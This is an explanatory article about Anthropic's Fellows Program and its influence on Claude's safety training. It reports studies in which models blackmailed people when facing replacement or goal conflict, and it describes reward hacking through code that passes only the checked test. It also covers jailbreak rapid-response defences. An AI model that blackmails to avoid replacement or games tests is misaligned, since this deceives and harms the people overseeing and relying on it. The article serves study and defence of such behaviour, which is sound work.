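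People outside Anthropic use Petri too. The UK's AI Security Institute tried a pre-release version on Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In March 2026, the Anthropic alignment blog published a study of how easy it is to tell Petri's coding transcripts from real ones. Version 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. With that version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

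### Blackmail and Claude's safety training

Fellows also tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. According to Anthropic, models from several developers behaved harmfully, including by blackmailing people, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Researchers call this agentic misalignment because the model is acting as an agent, not just answering questions.

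According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic responded by making agentic misalignment one of the first alignment faults it actively tried to fix, and it used the blackmail scenario to measure progress. Its own checks during the training of Claude 4 had found the same problem, so the company might have acted without the fellows.

Training Claude on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also contained good reasoning about ethics, but Kutasov and colleagues still worried that they were teaching Claude to pass one test. They got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data by using conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations look very little like the test, so the improvement is more likely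 to carry over to new situations.

Anthropic has applied techniques from this work to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Fellows helped define a problem and a way to measure it, while the remedies seem to have come mostly from staff. The fellows' work still influenced Claude, and it is a stronger example of such influence than either of the two training methods that fellows developed themselves.

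### Model spec midtraining

One of those methods, from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), targets the same fault. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave; Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text and then on examples of good behaviour, but the examples don't always show which principle is behind them. The method adds a stage between these two, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

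In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed them to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about one spec each, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

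The method also reduced average misalignment in the blackmail scenarios, from 68% to 5% in one open Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. The main alternative, training on examples with written-out reasoning, left rates of 48% and 14%. With enough examples, however, the alternative caught up on the second model, so the new stage may matter less to a developer with plenty of training data.

Li and colleagues then used the method to compare specs. They started with five rules and added either the reasons for each rule or a longer list of sub-rules. Both additions helped, but the reasons were better at stopping models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules.

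Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, the first two authors, were fellows. The other three, Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov, work at Anthropic, and Marks and Kutasov advised the project. All three also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, which came out three days later and describes a very similar method. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They say that Anthropic aligns Claude partly through documents of this kind.

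The dates make it doubtful that the fellows' method went straight into Claude. Anthropic was already using such documents for Opus 4.5, which was out by January 2026, months before the fellows published. In April 2025, soon after the first cohort was due to start, Anthropic's alignment blog published a post on changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. More likely, the fellows took a technique that staff already had, developed it on open models and adapted it to compare specs. Kutasov worked on both projects, so the two teams could easily have shared findings with each other before publication.

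Evidence on the wider technique is also mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about aligned AI gave much the same results as training on documents about misaligned AI, at least on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI used different documents, which may well explain the difference, and remains interested in other versions.

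### Inoculation prompting

Wichers had already worked with another fellow, Aram Ebtekar, on *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested a way to reduce how much a model learns to cheat from flawed training data. Many of the programming answers in such data work only on the example that the grader will check, and training on them normally teaches a model to cheat. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues left the answers unchanged but added to the questions an explicit request for code that works only on the given test. When they later asked for code without that request, the model cheated less than one trained on the original questions.

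As Wichers and colleagues explain it, a model that already cheats on request doesn't need to change much to produce a cheating answer, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow the instructions at all, yet some of them still worked.

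The method reduced cheating, sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one test where every training answer was a cheat, two of the four instructions still left the model better at writing correct code than before. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond". Two of the six models also became more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to, which could make them easier to misuse.

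Of the fellows, Wichers ran the experiments in the four main settings and worked out how to choose the instructions, and Ebtekar developed the theory. Three MATS participants built the proof of concept. Marks and Fabien Roger were among the advisers. A separate team was testing the same idea, and one of its members, Daniel Tan, suggested the name. If Anthropic trains Claude this way, the idea could have reached the company through several people.

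The fellows' inoculation paper doesn't establish whether Anthropic uses the method to train Claude. It tested only other companies' models and left reinforcement learning, an important part of Claude's training, for later work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's staff reduced misalignment by putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved answers. This looks related to the fellows' method but shouldn't be counted as a use of it, because it teaches the model to resist a bad instruction, whereas inoculation pairs a bad instruction with bad answers.

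### Rapid response to jailbreaks

In its strongest claim about the use of fellows' work, Anthropic says that a fellow developed a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and that this work was "a key component" of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. Because no defence will stop every attack, the developer watches for new ones and, after seeing only a few examples, blocks the whole class they belong to.

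It is hard to tell which fellow and which project Anthropic means. The description of the fellow's work is almost the same as the Anthropic alignment blog's summary of *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples*. But the blog lists that paper under November 2024, a month before Anthropic launched the program and four months before the first fellows were due to start.

Another clue is that Anthropic dates that work to a year before a project in which fellows' AI agents found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. Anthropic's posting for applications due by January 12, 2026 already listed the smart contract project as past work, and there were no fellows a year before that project.

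Anthropic probably means the 2024 paper and is using "fellow" loosely for an outside collaborator or for someone who joined the program afterwards. Alternatively, a fellow in the first cohort may have adapted the method for Claude, and "a year" may be only approximate. On either reading, Anthropic put an outsider's research into its safeguards. If Anthropic means the 2024 paper, though, the credit belongs to the earlier collaborations that led to the program.

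### How many fellows join Anthropic?

Fellows can also bring what they have learned into the company by taking a job there. Minh Le, whom Anthropic credits for the subliminal learning project, is an author of *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic has given several figures for how often fellows are hired and how often they publish:

| Fellows covered | Research | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined Anthropic |
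| "Previous cohorts", January 2026 posting | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Previous cohorts, May 2026 posting | | 25% to 50% received an offer |
| Current program page | Over 65% published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined to work on AI safety |

These figures measure different things, so the apparent decline may not be a real one. Fellows can turn down offers, so the share who join should be lower than the share who receive offers. A fellow can also produce a paper without publishing it, or publish a tool or blog post without writing a paper. Recent fellows have had less time to produce or publish work. The range in the May posting might reflect differences between cohorts, which a single average would hide.

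The number of fellows Anthropic hires has certainly grown. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the pilot, so "over 40%" would have been about five to seven people. If all of the 200 or more fellows since then belonged to past cohorts, 35% would be at least 70. The true number may be smaller, because the July 2026 cohort was still under way when applications for January closed. With 150 past fellows, for example, it would be 53. A reasonable guess seems to be 50 to 70 hires in under two years, which is a lot of safety researchers for one company to recruit through a single program.

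Anthropic made an even larger claim in a 2025 job posting for a program lead, writing that its work with fellows "and similar programs" had in recent months led to most of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. This covers one team over a short period, and "similar programs" presumably includes MATS, so one can't credit all of it to the Fellows Program. The claim is believable, however, because two of the three entries on the team's blog for July 2025, shortly before the posting, are fellows' projects, on subliminal learning and inverse scaling. Fellows' projects also made up two of the three entries for May 2026.

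If the claim was right, a good part of what the team publishes depends on fellows, and many of its newer members used to be fellows.

### Independence, talent and capabilities

Because the program is so close to Anthropic, critics could object that the company decides what its fellows study. Projects normally start from a mentor's idea, so few fellows are likely to investigate, for example, whether Anthropic releases models too quickly.

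Fellows have still reported results unflattering to Anthropic, including that Claude resorts to blackmail and that it loses accuracy on simple counting when it reasons for too long. They mostly publish their work and use open models, so outsiders can check much of it. Anthropic's influence is more likely to affect which questions go unasked, which publication can't correct. Anthropic recognised a version of this problem when it gave Petri away, explaining that independence from any AI lab would help people see the results as neutral.

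A second worry is that the program draws safety researchers into a company that is building some of the most capable models. Recruitment is one of the program's aims. In January 2026, Anthropic was looking for fellows interested in a full-time job there, although it didn't guarantee any offers. Independent organisations and universities need the same people and can rarely pay as much.

How much they lose depends on what the fellows would otherwise have done. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, some of whom might never have worked on AI safety without the program. Most past fellows didn't join Anthropic. The company says it has helped many find safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. People also leave Anthropic, as Joe Benton did for METR. The program has probably made the field larger while giving Anthropic the first chance to hire many of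 the newcomers.

The newest concern is that the reinforcement learning and ML systems workstreams may improve capabilities. The program's reputation for safety could attract people to that work who wouldn't have applied for it directly. Each workstream has its own mentors, so a project on training efficiency doesn't have to take a mentor away from safety. But Anthropic considers applicants for every workstream by default, so a good engineer who would have been happy working on either safety or capabilities could end up working on capabilities.

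Even within safety research, methods that make a model safer could also make it cheaper to build, so the two aims are hard to separate. Inoculation prompting lets a developer teach a model useful skills from flawed data, and Li and colleagues matched the results of ordinary alignment training with as little as a sixtieth of the examples.
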